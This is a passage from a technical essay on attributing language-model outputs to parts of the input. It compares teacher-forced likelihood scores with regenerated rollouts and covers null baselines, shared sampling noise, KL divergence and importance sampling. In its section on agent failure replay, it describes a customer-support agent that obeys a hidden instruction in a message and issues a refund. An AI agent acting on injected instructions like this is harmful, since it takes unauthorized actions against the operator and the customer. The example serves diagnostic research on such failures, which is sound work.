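| Random deletions with regeneration | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Simple word matching ranks sixth of eight methods on entailment, second on embedding similarity and first on likelihood. Llama's own explanations look mildly helpful on entailment and worse than useless on the other two. Across all eight methods, the rankings by embedding similarity and by likelihood differ only by two swaps of adjacent methods, although only embedding similarity uses regenerated text. The rankings by entailment and by embedding similarity differ much more, although both use regenerated text. In this experiment, at least, the choice of comparison function affected the rankings more than whether the text was regenerated.

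Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard because, unlike likelihood, it should tolerate paraphrase. If a deletion leads the model to express the same fact in other words, the probability of the original wording can drop sharply. But entailment classifiers normally assign one of three labels, "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and Rezaee and colleagues removed "neutral" to force a decision. A new biography that omits a birth date neither implies nor contradicts the original statement about it, so the score depends on which of the two wrong labels the classifier assigns. Omission is a likely result of deleting a fact, so this may distort comprehensiveness in particular.

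*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* also compares several such functions. If the output has a clear purpose, I think the safest default is to compare task outcomes and add a text measure to catch other changes.

### Separating the effect from chance

If the ten-token model is run once with the full input and once without S, and the two outputs take different routes, this is weak evidence that S mattered. Two independent runs on the full input take different routes with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18% of the time. A run without S and a run on the full input take different routes 50% of the time, so disagreement is less than three times as likely when deleting S has this effect as when it has none.

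Any free-running score that compares pairs of outputs needs this kind of baseline, a null comparison, which makes the same measurement with nothing deleted. Simply subtracting the null rate can go wrong, however. Suppose a deletion makes the model more decisive and raises the probability of "left" from 0.9 to 1. Runs with and without the deleted text now disagree only 10% of the time, which is less than the 18% for the unchanged input, so the subtraction gives a negative effect. It is better to subtract the average of the disagreement rates within the two conditions. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of "left" before and after the deletion, then

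$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

This is zero only when the probabilities are equal. For S it gives 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16, the square of the 0.4 change in the chance of going left.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test for free text. The method samples outputs, embeds them, and constructs null and alternative distributions. It produces an effect size, which measures how far the outputs shifted, and a p-value, which measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a shift at least that large. It works with any model a user can sample from.

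gSMILE also computes a p-value. It pools the words of the original answer and the new answer, splits the pool at random 100,000 times, and counts how often a random split gives a larger distance than the real one. This tests whether two particular texts use noticeably different words. Two answers to the same prompt could easily differ that much, so a low p-value doesn't show that the change to the prompt caused the difference. For that, the experimenter needs repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, to measure how much they vary by chance.

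How many rollouts are enough? With 100 per condition and success rates near one half, the 95% margin on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100} + \frac{0.25}{100}} = 0.139$$

or 14 percentage points. This is enough to detect the loss of S, which changes the route by 40 points, but not a sentence that changes it by five. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 770 rollouts per condition. Testing many sentences adds another difficulty. If an input has 50 sentences and none of them matters, a test at the 5% level will still flag two or three on average.

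Repeating the entire analysis is a simple way to check how much the scores vary. Dehghani and colleagues did so ten times for one short question, with 64 changed prompts each time. The standard deviation of a word's score was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1. Although they come from a single question, these results suggest that enough rollouts for one model may be too few for another. Rezaee and colleagues averaged over only three random seeds. That is reasonable for comparing methods over a whole dataset, where errors on individual biographies largely cancel out, but it would be too few to explain a single biography.

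### Sharing the sampling noise

Another way to reduce chance differences is to give both runs the same luck. The usual technique is the Gumbel-max construction. At output position $t$, the sampler draws a random number $U_{t,k}$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary $V$, from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks

$$y_t = \underset{k \in V}{\arg\max}\,\big[\log p(k \mid x, y_{<t}) + U_{t,k}\big]$$

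This method samples each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. Its advantage is that all the randomness is in the numbers $U_{t,k}$, which the experimenter can reuse after a deletion.

For the route in the ten-token example, the model turns left whenever $U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{left}}$ is below $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of "left". This threshold is 2.2 with the full input and 0 without S. With the same noise, two runs on the full input always agree. A run with S and a run without it disagree only when the difference falls between 0 and 2.2, which happens 40% of the time, and the change is always from left to right. This 40% is exactly the drop in the probability of "left". With independent noise, the disagreement rates were 18% for two runs on the full input and 50% when one run lacked S.

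Sharing noise between paired runs improves precision most when the effect is small. If a deletion lowers the chance of "left" from 50% to 45%, 100 independent runs per condition give a margin of error of 14 percentage points, while 100 pairs with shared noise give a margin of about four. Matching that precision with independent runs would take roughly ten times as many runs.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) showed that this adds almost no overhead to generation. Their program saves the state of the random number generator at each position and recreates the noise when needed, instead of storing the noise for every token in the vocabulary. They also point out that the construction has counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can be picked only if its probability has risen relative to the original token's.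 If a model picked A with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, it will pick A again when the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3.

If nobody saved the random states, it is still possible to sample noise values that are consistent with an existing text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) derived a method for this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. At each position, the method samples the score of the chosen token, then samples the scores of all other tokens, constrained to be lower. Subtracting the model's contribution from each score leaves the noise. Many different noise values could have produced the same text, so the method gives a plausible sample of the noise rather than the actual values.

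Shared noise becomes less useful once the two texts diverge. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence, and let the model continue. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words, but with shared noise it matched for the whole of the next sentence and the start of the one after. Then the wording changed slightly, and the plot changed too. Lyra ends up alone, having lost her crew and family, while Maeve is reunited with her lost love. Over 4,000 altered outputs from two models, shared noise kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did, but as this story shows, the ending can still be completely different.

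Once one text has an extra word, reusing the same noise is hardly better than drawing fresh noise, because the noise is tied to a position in the output. The noise for position 40, for example, then applies to different points in two different sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues saw small differences in token choice accumulate quickly in the same way when they altered a model instead of its input. In one case, Llama 3 described a man as a weightlifter, while its instruction-tuned version, using the same noise, described him as a squash player.

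The same token can also mean different things in different contexts. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent in a text adventure that chooses option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In a new situation with a lion, option 2 means facing the lion. Shared noise still favours "2", even though that choice is no longer cautious. Deleting one item from a numbered list could cause the same problem by renumbering the rest. Pona and colleagues therefore classify actions by meaning, such as cautious or brave, and carry over the classification instead of the token. In their tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the meaning more consistent than token-level noise sharing did.

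Shared noise affects the precision of a free-running score averaged over many rollouts, but it doesn't bias the score, because each run still samples correctly from its own distribution. We can't learn from one matched pair of stories whether the name Maeve makes happy endings more likely, but we could from hundreds of pairs, however far the texts diverge.

### Why greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem

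Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes the randomness but also most of the information about a deletion's effect. If a deletion lowers the probability of "left" from 0.9 to 0.6, "left" is still the most probable token, so the output doesn't change and the free-running score is zero. Under sampling, the same deletion would raise the number of right turns in a thousand rollouts from about 100 to about 400. The log-probability of "left" also drops by 0.41 nats.

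The opposite error occurs near a tie. A fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 is tiny, but it flips the greedy output and produces the largest possible score. If the system uses greedy decoding, these results are correct for it on that exact input. But they don't show how close the model was to producing a different output, and a slightly different input could give very different scores.

Greedy decoding may not be repeatable. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that a hosted model's output can vary at temperature 0, the greedy setting, because rounding depends on how the server groups requests. Some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting. A local model replays exactly if it processes one request at a time with a fixed seed, but the null comparison is still necessary for a hosted model.

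### Finding the step that committed an agent to failure

Chance is a bigger problem for agents, because every step of a run may involve a random choice. Shah's system records an agent's run as a series of states, actions and tool results, followed by an outcome score between 0 and 1. A user can then change something at one step and let the agent continue from there many times. The user can redraw the action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history (including by deleting part of it) or switch to another model.

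The null intervention resamples the action without changing the state or the model. Suppose an agent fails in 60% of its runs on some task, and the recorded run is one of the failures. If a developer deletes an irrelevant sentence from the history and lets the agent try again, it will succeed 40% of the time. The deletion seems to help when compared with the recorded run, but it has no effect, because the null intervention at the same step also leads to success 40% of the time.

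Shah also uses the null intervention to find the step responsible for a failure. The system keeps all actions before step $k$, redraws the action at $k$, lets the agent continue, and measures how far the failure rate falls below that of the recorded run. It reports a confidence interval for each step. Redrawing one action also redraws every action after it, which makes the responsible step hard to isolate. Suppose a failed run has three steps, only the second matters, and the agent chooses badly there 30% of the time. Redrawing step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Redrawing step 1 has the same effect because it gives the agent another chance at step 2. Redrawing step 3 leaves the failure rate at 100%.

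The size of the effect therefore can't distinguish the first step from the second. Shah's point-of-commitment rule solves this by selecting the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. In this example that is step 2, the last point at which another try could still have prevented the failure. Shah demonstrates the rule on a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The rule selects the decision to refund rather than the later tool call that issued the refund.

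The step this rule selects depends on the number of rollouts, though. More rollouts narrow the intervals, so a later step with a small effect can become significant and replace an earlier one with a much larger effect. It seems wise to report the effect of every step along with the selected step.

The rule also names a single step, which is misleading when two steps cause a failure together. For such cases the system estimates a Shapley value for keeping each step's recorded action. Shah tested this on a synthetic agent that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total effect is $1 - q^2 = 0.91$, which implies that each step goes wrong with probability $q = 0.3$ when the system redraws it. The Shapley value of each step should then be

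$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

The system estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, about 0 for an irrelevant third step, and 0.909 for the total. By the same arithmetic, redrawing one step at a time gives effects of 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which add up to far more than the true total.

In another synthetic test, where one of three steps was decisive, the point-of-commitment rule found the right step. Testing on cases with a known answer is a strength of this work, given that language models asked to find the faulty step in a log reach only about 14% accuracy on the Who&When benchmark. But the synthetic agents are tiny and the demonstrations use simulated tools, so there is little evidence yet about long runs with real tools. Regenerating a run a hundred times is also impractical when its tools send emails or move money.

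Deletions also have the redrawing problem, because removing a sentence from the history at step $k$ changes the action at $k$ and redraws everything after it. The measured effect is therefore a total effect. Shah suggests shared noise could help isolate the direct effect on one step, but leaves this for later because the contexts diverge.

### What each score costs

Regenerating the output once takes about as much arithmetic as scoring the original once. Suppose the prompt has 100 sentences of 20 tokens each and the output has 500 tokens. With one sentence deleted, teacher-forced scoring processes 1,980 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens. Regenerating an output of the same length with caching also processes 2,480 tokens, but it takes longer because the model generates the output one token at a time.

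Most of the extra computation comes from repetition. The teacher-forced score needs one pass per deletion, while the free-running score might need 100 rollouts. Even if these rollouts share the cached prompt, the model processes about 52,000 tokens per deletion, 21 times as many as for the teacher-forced score. Testing all 100 sentences takes 101 passes with the teacher-forced score, while the free-running score requires generating 10,100 complete outputs, or about five million tokens. Running many rollouts in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation.

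Published methods usually generate only one output per changed input and use a regression to average out the noise. Even so, Rezaee and colleagues' version of random deletion with regeneration used 1,000 queries for a prompt of about 15 sentences. Their trained network needs 20,000 queries in advance and none afterwards, so it uses fewer queries in total when explaining more than 20 prompts. Dehghani and colleagues used 1,024 changed prompts to explain a single 16-word instruction. The comparison function adds relatively little time. With 60 changed prompts on GPT-3.5, gSMILE took 171 seconds with Word Mover's Distance, while a standard method using the much simpler cosine similarity took 157 seconds.

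The extra computation needed for regeneration doesn't necessarily produce better explanations. Rezaee and colleagues also ran their random-deletion method with the teacher-forced likelihood of the original sentence instead of regenerated text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the facts selected using likelihood had an entailment gap of 0.149, compared with 0.131 for the version that regenerated, so the likelihood score was slightly better at finding facts that mattered when the model wrote the biography again.

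An agent's rollout also includes tool calls and waiting time, and a robot's includes a physical or simulated attempt at the task. The number of rollouts then depends more on how often the environment can be reset to the same starting state than on the price of tokens.

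## What each score measures and how the two are related

People often explain the difference between the two scores with terms from causal inference: teacher forcing measures a deletion's direct effects, and regeneration measures its total effect. The argument goes like this:

1. A deletion can change the prefix, and a changed prefix changes the tokens that follow it. The prefix therefore carries part of the deletion's effect.
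2. Teacher forcing holds the prefix fixed, which blocks that part.
3. So the teacher-forced score contains only direct effects, while regeneration lets the prefix change and captures the total effect.

This is correct for any single token but wrong for the log-probability drop $D$, which sums over all the tokens. That sum is also a total effect, but on the very narrow event that the model writes exactly the original text.

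### Direct and total effects

The standard example is a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of clots. The pill's total effect is the difference in clot risk between taking it and not taking it, with pregnancies occurring as they normally would. Its direct effect is the difference when pregnancy is the same in both cases. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the formal definition to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, which Judea Pearl later adopted under a different name.

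Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, distinguishes two versions of the direct effect. The controlled version fixes the intermediate variable at a value the experimenter chooses. The natural version leaves it at whatever value it would have had without the change. In simple cases, the natural effect is an average of controlled effects. Write $x$ for the full input, $x'$ for the altered one, $z$ for the prefix and $Y$ for some quantity measured at the next step. With the sign chosen so that a loss is positive, as in $D$, the natural direct effect is

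$$\sum_z \big[\mathbb E(Y \mid x, z) - \mathbb E(Y \mid x', z)\big]\, P(z \mid x)$$

A text generator is one of these simple cases, because the experimenter sets the input and each token has its own independent random draw. Each term of $D$ is then a controlled direct effect of the deletion on one token's log-probability, with the prefix fixed at its original value. Averaging over many original outputs gives the natural direct effect.

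There is good evidence that the prefix carries part of an input's effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes experiments in which models received a hint favouring one answer to a multiple-choice question. The experiments separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the model's written reasoning. The indirect effect was significant even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

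Whether an effect counts as direct depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) applies the same definitions inside a language model, where the intermediate variables are the network's internal components. The effect of disabling one component is total if the others can respond and direct if they are frozen. A teacher-forced token score freezes only the written prefix and lets every internal component respond to the deletion, so it would be a total effect under that paper's definitions.

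Teacher forcing can even measure an effect that has spread through many steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text. Its experiments alter the hidden reasoning and then score a fixed answer string by teacher forcing, which avoids the noise of sampling an answer. Only the answer is fixed, so a change to one hidden step can still affect later ones.

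### Why the sum is a total effect

A two-token version of the route example shows the effect of adding up the terms. The model writes "left" or "right", then a street name. Whatever the instructions contain, it writes "Mill" with probability 0.9 after "left" and 0.1 after "right". Deleting sentence S lowers the probability of "left" from 0.9 to 0.5, as before.

With the prefix fixed at "left", deleting S doesn't change the probability of "Mill", so the direct effect on the second token is zero. But the total effect is large. The model writes "Mill" in 82% of its runs with the full input ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$) and in 50% without S. All of that change passes through the first token, so the teacher-forced term for "Mill" doesn't measure it.

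But the chance of the complete text "left Mill" falls from 0.81 to 0.45, and

$$\ln \frac{0.81}{0.45} = \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} = 0.588$$

This equals the sum of the two teacher-forced terms, 0.588 and 0. The sum is complete because the exact text includes its own prefix, so the loss at "left" already accounts for every run that goes right and never reaches "left Mill".

The same holds for outputs of any length, since the product of the token probabilities along $y$ is the probability that a free run writes $y$:

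$$e^{-D} = \frac{p(y \mid x')}{p(y \mid x)} = \frac{\text{chance that a free run from } x' \text{ writes exactly } y}{\text{chance that a free run from } x \text{ writes exactly } y}$$

The free-running score $F$ also uses these chances if its comparison function is 1 when the output matches $y$ exactly and 0 otherwise. In the ten-token example, this $F$ is $0.349 - 0.194 = 0.155$ for S and $0.349 - 0.036 = 0.312$ for R, so it ranks R above S, as $D$ does. $D$ compares the two probabilities as a log ratio, while this version of $F$ takes their difference.

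Research on memorised training data relies on this identity. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model with 13 billion parameters the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. From one teacher-forced pass, without sampling, they found that the model would continue with the book's exact words 14.3% of the time. An experimenter who relies on sampling needs about 300 samples to be 95% sure of seeing an event with a 1% chance at least once, and around 100,000 to estimate a 0.1% chance reliably. Sampling would never work for a long output, whose exact text might have a probability of $10^{-46}$, so teacher forcing is the only practical way to measure this total effect.

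The identity holds under two conditions. First, the probabilities must match the system's decoding settings. Cooper and colleagues, for example, sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescaled those tokens' probabilities to sum to one. With these settings, if a deletion pushes any token of the original output out of the top 40, the model can't generate that output and $D$ is infinite. Second, the score must include the probability of the marker that ends the output. Otherwise it gives the probability that an output begins with $y$.

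$D$ is a weak measure of the total effect because many other texts would serve as well as the original. In the *Gatsby* example, counting two near-copies of the passage raised the chance of a match from 14.3% to at least 35.8%. Adding up all such variants by teacher forcing is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than $10^{12}$ texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two positions. An outcome such as "the model goes left" covers even more texts, and regeneration estimates its probability without listing them.

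### The average drop is a KL divergence

So far $D$ has been a score for one original output. We can also sample many outputs from the full input, score each one and take the average. The result is the KL divergence from the altered model's distribution over whole texts to the original one:

$$\mathbb E_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\, D(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x')} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

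It is zero only if the deletion leaves the probability of every possible output unchanged, and positive otherwise.

To calculate it for the ten-token example, suppose that each token has just one alternative, which takes the remaining probability. For S, only the first token matters:

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

For R, each of the nine wording tokens contributes $0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.3} = 0.116$, for a total of 1.047. These averages are much lower than the drops of 0.588 and 2.262 for the original output used earlier, because that output contained the likelier token at every step, and those are the tokens that lose probability. Outputs with some unlikely tokens have smaller or even negative drops.

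Negative drops are fairly common. For S, they occur in the 10% of original runs that go right. For R, they occur in the 22.5% of outputs that contain at least two of the less likely wording tokens. An experimenter who saved one of those outputs would conclude that deleting R made the text more likely.

$D$ can also miss an effect completely when it is computed from a single output. Suppose a model goes left, right or straight with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a deletion changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the original output was "left", $D$ is zero, although the deletion has shifted 30% of runs from right to straight. The average of $D$ over original outputs is 0.416, so averaging reveals the change.

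How many outputs does a good average require? Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the simple average is noisy and can be negative even though the true divergence can't be. Their remedy uses the fact that the divergence splits into steps:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t \mathbb E_{y_{<t} \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t})\big)$$

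At each step they compare the two complete next-token distributions instead of looking only at the sampled token. This never increases the variance, and it adds no model runs because the forward pass has already computed those distributions. In the ten-token example, the step divergences don't depend on the prefix, so one output gives exactly 0.368 for S and 1.047 for R. With the simple average, the standard deviation for a single output is 0.66 for S and 1.21 for R, both larger than the quantities themselves.

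This formula also shows where the usual causal reading is wrong. Each term on the right is a natural direct effect on one step, while the left side is a total effect on the distribution of complete outputs. The direct effects add up exactly to the total because the quantity is a KL divergence over whole texts. Direct effects don't add up this way for most outcomes. Pearl shows that the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects in linear models but not in general.

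A divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a deletion made the outcome better or worse. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) defines direct, indirect and total effects as divergences and discusses the drawbacks. These measures detect any change in a distribution, including a change in its spread, but the results are in bits, and someone deciding whether to quit smoking would probably rather know how much quitting lowers the risk of cancer.

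### A limit on the change in any outcome

The average drop does put a ceiling on how much an outcome can change. For any event $A$ that depends on the input only through the output, Pinsker's inequality states that

$$\big|P(A \mid x) - P(A \mid x')\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

with the divergence in nats. The same ceiling applies to the free-running score $F$ for any comparison function of one output that ranges from 0 to 1. It wouldn't apply if, for example, a human judge read the altered prompt along with the answer.

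| | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Drop for the original output (nats) | 0.588 | 2.262 |
| Average drop, or KL divergence (nats) | 0.368 | 1.047 |
| Largest change in any outcome's probability that the inequality allows | 0.429 | 0.724 |
| Actual change in the chance of going left | 0.4 | 0 |

For S, the ceiling is close to the actual change. For R, it allows a change of 72 points in the choice of route when there is none. An identity in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) explains the difference. If we sort texts into groups, the divergence between two text distributions has two parts:

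$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{texts}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{groups}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{texts within each group})$$

where the last term is an average over the groups. Let the groups be the routes. For S, all 0.368 nats lie between the routes. For R, all 1.047 nats lie within them, since the deletion changes how the model phrases a route but not which one it picks. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the groups alone would give a ceiling of zero for R, which is correct. But that requires the probability of each route under both inputs, and in most real tasks we would have to regenerate the output to estimate it.

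A small average drop therefore limits how much the deletion can change the probability of any outcome, but the limit soon becomes useless as the drop grows. If the average drop is zero, the deletion has no effect on any outcome. To guarantee that no outcome's probability changes by more than five percentage points, the divergence must be at most 0.005 nats over the entire output, which is hard to meet for a text of several hundred tokens. If R affected 18 wording tokens instead of nine, the divergence would exceed 2 nats and the ceiling would exceed 100%. The ceiling from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, always stays below 100%, but with 100 such tokens it allows a change of more than 99.999 percentage points.

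### Predicting free runs from the original outputs

The drops contain more information than their average, and in principle they can replace regeneration completely. The method is importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) writes out the identity for generated sequences. For an input deletion, the weight of an original output $z$ is $e^{-D(z)}$:

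$$\mathbb E_{z' \sim p(\cdot \mid x')}\, g(z') = \mathbb E_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{-D(z)}\, g(z)\big]$$

The left side is the average outcome when the model runs freely on the altered input. The right side uses only outputs from the full input and their teacher-forced scores.

Of 1,000 original rollouts with S in the input, about 900 go left and 100 go right. Each left-going output has a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.556$, and each right-going one has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The weighted counts are 500 and 500, which shows how the model would behave without S without generating any rollouts with S deleted.

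This works only if the original runs cover everything the altered model might write. Suppose "left" were certain with the full input and had a probability of 0.5 after the deletion. No original run would go right, so reweighting the original runs could not show that half of the new runs do. In this case, the weights would average 0.5 instead of the expected 1, which is a warning sign. The problem is severe with greedy decoding, because all the original runs are identical. Sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens can also exclude outputs that matter.

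Long outputs are a problem even when the coverage is complete. For R, a likely wording token multiplies the weight by $0.7/0.9 = 0.78$ and an unlikely one multiplies it by $0.3/0.1 = 3$. The mean squared weight after nine tokens is

$$\left(\frac{0.7^2}{0.9} + \frac{0.3^2}{0.1}\right)^9 = 1.444^9 = 27.4$$

The usual rule of thumb is that the effective sample size equals the number of samples divided by the mean squared weight. For R, a thousand original rollouts are therefore equivalent to about 37 new ones. For S, the mean squared weight is 2.8, so they are equivalent to about 360. If R affected 27 wording tokens, the mean squared weight would be about 20,500, and a thousand original rollouts would be equivalent to less than one new rollout.

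The reason is that the two models rarely produce the same kind of text. Without R, 54% of outputs contain at least three of the unlikely wording tokens, compared with only 5% of the original outputs. That 5% must therefore represent more than half of the new distribution.

Reinforcement learning for language models has the same difficulty, because researchers often update a model using text written by an older version of it. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of whole-sequence weights grows exponentially with length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) says that the weights can span several orders of magnitude on long agent runs, so a few samples dominate the average.

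A common workaround is to weight each token by its own probability ratio. This is much more stable, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that it leaves out the correction for the prefix. The paper proposes multiplying the ratios through the current token and ignoring the later ones. This helps with deletions when an early part of the output determines the outcome. In the ten-token example, the first token determines the route, and deleting R doesn't change that token's probability. The weight through the first token is therefore exactly 1 for every original run, and the estimate excludes the nine noisy wording ratios.

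What do separate token weights estimate, if not the outcome of a free run? Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, explain that they correct each choice but keep the histories that the old model wrote. For a deletion, this amounts to altering the input at one step only, letting the original model do everything else, and adding up the effects over all steps. If $J$ is the true average outcome after the deletion and $L$ is the estimate built from these separate effects, their result becomes

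$$|J - L| \le 2A \Big(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest shift in next-token probability at step $t$, and $A$ is the most that a single choice can change the expected outcome. The possible error depends on the sum of the shifts over the whole run, so many small shifts can matter as much as one large one.

For example, suppose an agent fails only if two steps both go wrong, and a deletion raises the chance of an error at each step from 0.1 to 0.5. The failure rate rises from 1% to 25%, or 24 percentage points. Applying the deletion at only one step raises the rate to 5%, an effect of four points. The two single-step effects add up to eight points, a third of the true change. The bound allows for this error but is too loose to predict it, because it comes to 1.15 and a failure rate can't change by more than 1.

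### The Attribution Contract

Many disagreements over which input mattered arise because people measured different things without saying what they measured. *The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes that anyone who reports an importance score should state five things, abbreviated SCOPE: the score, the conditions held fixed, the output being explained, the generative process, and the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input that can receive credit. These five items distinguish the two scores in the route example as follows.

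| Element | Log-probability drop | Free-running score |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of the original text | Chance of going left |
| Held fixed | The original output | Nothing in the output |
| Output being explained | The ten original tokens | The route |
| Process | One token after another | One token after another |
| Eligible features | Sentences of the instructions | Sentences of the instructions |

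Nguyen describes three contracts for ordinary left-to-right generators, all of which use the likelihood of existing text. One explains a single token by the prompt and the prefix together. Another explains a single token by the prompt alone, with the prefix fixed. The span-level contract explains a longer stretch of output by the prompt. To test a span-level explanation, the experimenter alters the prompt and scores the original output again. Regenerating the output would test "a different contract", because the result would no longer concern the original text.

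This rule is sound, but the explanation of the span-level contract is easy to misread. Nguyen says that a word in the prompt can affect the last token indirectly through its effect on the first. This is true of a free run, but the span-level score keeps the original first token in place, so the term for the last token doesn't include this indirect influence. As with "left Mill", the change enters the sum through the term for the first token. Someone who uses the token-level terms to trace where the influence went will therefore place it too early in the text.

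Leaving the contract unstated leads to what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, the mistake of treating credit given to the model's own earlier words as an answer to a question about the prompt. Suppose a model summarises a document and invents a name. A developer applies an attribution method to the document and the partial summary together, and most of the credit goes to the words just before the name. The method measures what contributes to next-token prediction, and nearby words are nearly always useful for that, so the result doesn't show that the document had nothing to do with the error.

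The proposed correction restricts the credit to the document and holds the partial summary fixed. This is better, but it still measures only a direct effect. A misleading sentence in the document might lead the model to begin "The minister, who was accompanied by", which makes a name likely to come next. Holding that opening fixed excludes the sentence's influence on it. Scoring the summary from its first word would include that influence, and regenerating the summary without the sentence would show whether the model still invents a name.

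Conditions inside the network can also matter. Nguyen tested this with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its scores should sum to the change in the model's output. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the sum was off by a large and unstable amount when the choice of subnetworks could change along the path. Holding the choice fixed reduced the error substantially. The rankings still passed deletion and insertion tests under the conditions that had produced them, so the scores weren't useless even though they didn't sum correctly. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the test doesn't show how the method behaves on longer outputs.

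The contract makes a claim precise, but it doesn't help anyone decide which claim to investigate.

### Do users want the total effect?

One objection to teacher forcing is that it describes a situation that never occurs in use. If an operator removes a document from a prompt, the model will write something new rather than continue the text it wrote when the document was there, and the operator wants to know what it will write. Pearl makes the same point with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease. To decide whether the drug benefits patients who use aspirin as they do now, a doctor needs the total effect.

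The objection is correct for decisions about what to put in a prompt, but other questions call for a direct effect. If the drug's manufacturer could eliminate the headaches, it would want to know how well the drug works without the extra aspirin. Likewise, if a developer wanted a person to write an agent's plan and the model to carry it out, the relevant effect of a deletion would be the one with the plan held fixed, because the deletion could no longer change the plan.

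Direct effects can also be used to test for discrimination, but the auditor must be careful about what to hold fixed. Pearl cites a court ruling in which the question is whether an employer would have made the same decision about a person of a different race if everything else had been the same. Suppose a language model reads a job application, summarises it and recommends whether to hire. Deleting the applicant's gender while keeping the original summary measures the direct effect on the recommendation. But the model wrote that summary, so holding it fixed would hide any bias in it. The applicant's qualifications exist independently of the employer, so an auditor should hold those fixed and let the model write a new summary.

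Sometimes the exact text is the outcome of interest. If a publisher wants to know whether a sentence in the prompt makes a model more likely to reproduce a copyrighted paragraph word for word, the log-probability drop measures exactly that total effect, with far less computation than regeneration.

For most other purposes, the problem with $D$ is the event it scores, and an experimenter can often choose a better one while still using some teacher forcing. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before it answers "left" or "right". The experimenter can let it regenerate the reasoning after the deletion, then compute the probability of "left" instead of sampling an answer. This measures the deletion's total effect on the route, because the reasoning can change too. A run that ends with a 60% chance of "left" counts as 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1, which removes part of the sampling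 noise with almost no extra computation.

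## Differences that grow or shrink from step to step

A generator reads its own output, so a change at one step alters the input to the next step and may change that step's output too, which is called compounding divergence. The difference can grow, persist or fade, but a test that restores the original prefix at every step can't show which of these happens.

A one-line system shows why. Let $e_t$ be the difference at step $t$ between a run with the deletion and a run without it. The deletion adds 0.01 at every step, and the system multiplies the existing difference by $a$:

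$$e_t = a\,e_{t-1} + 0.01, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

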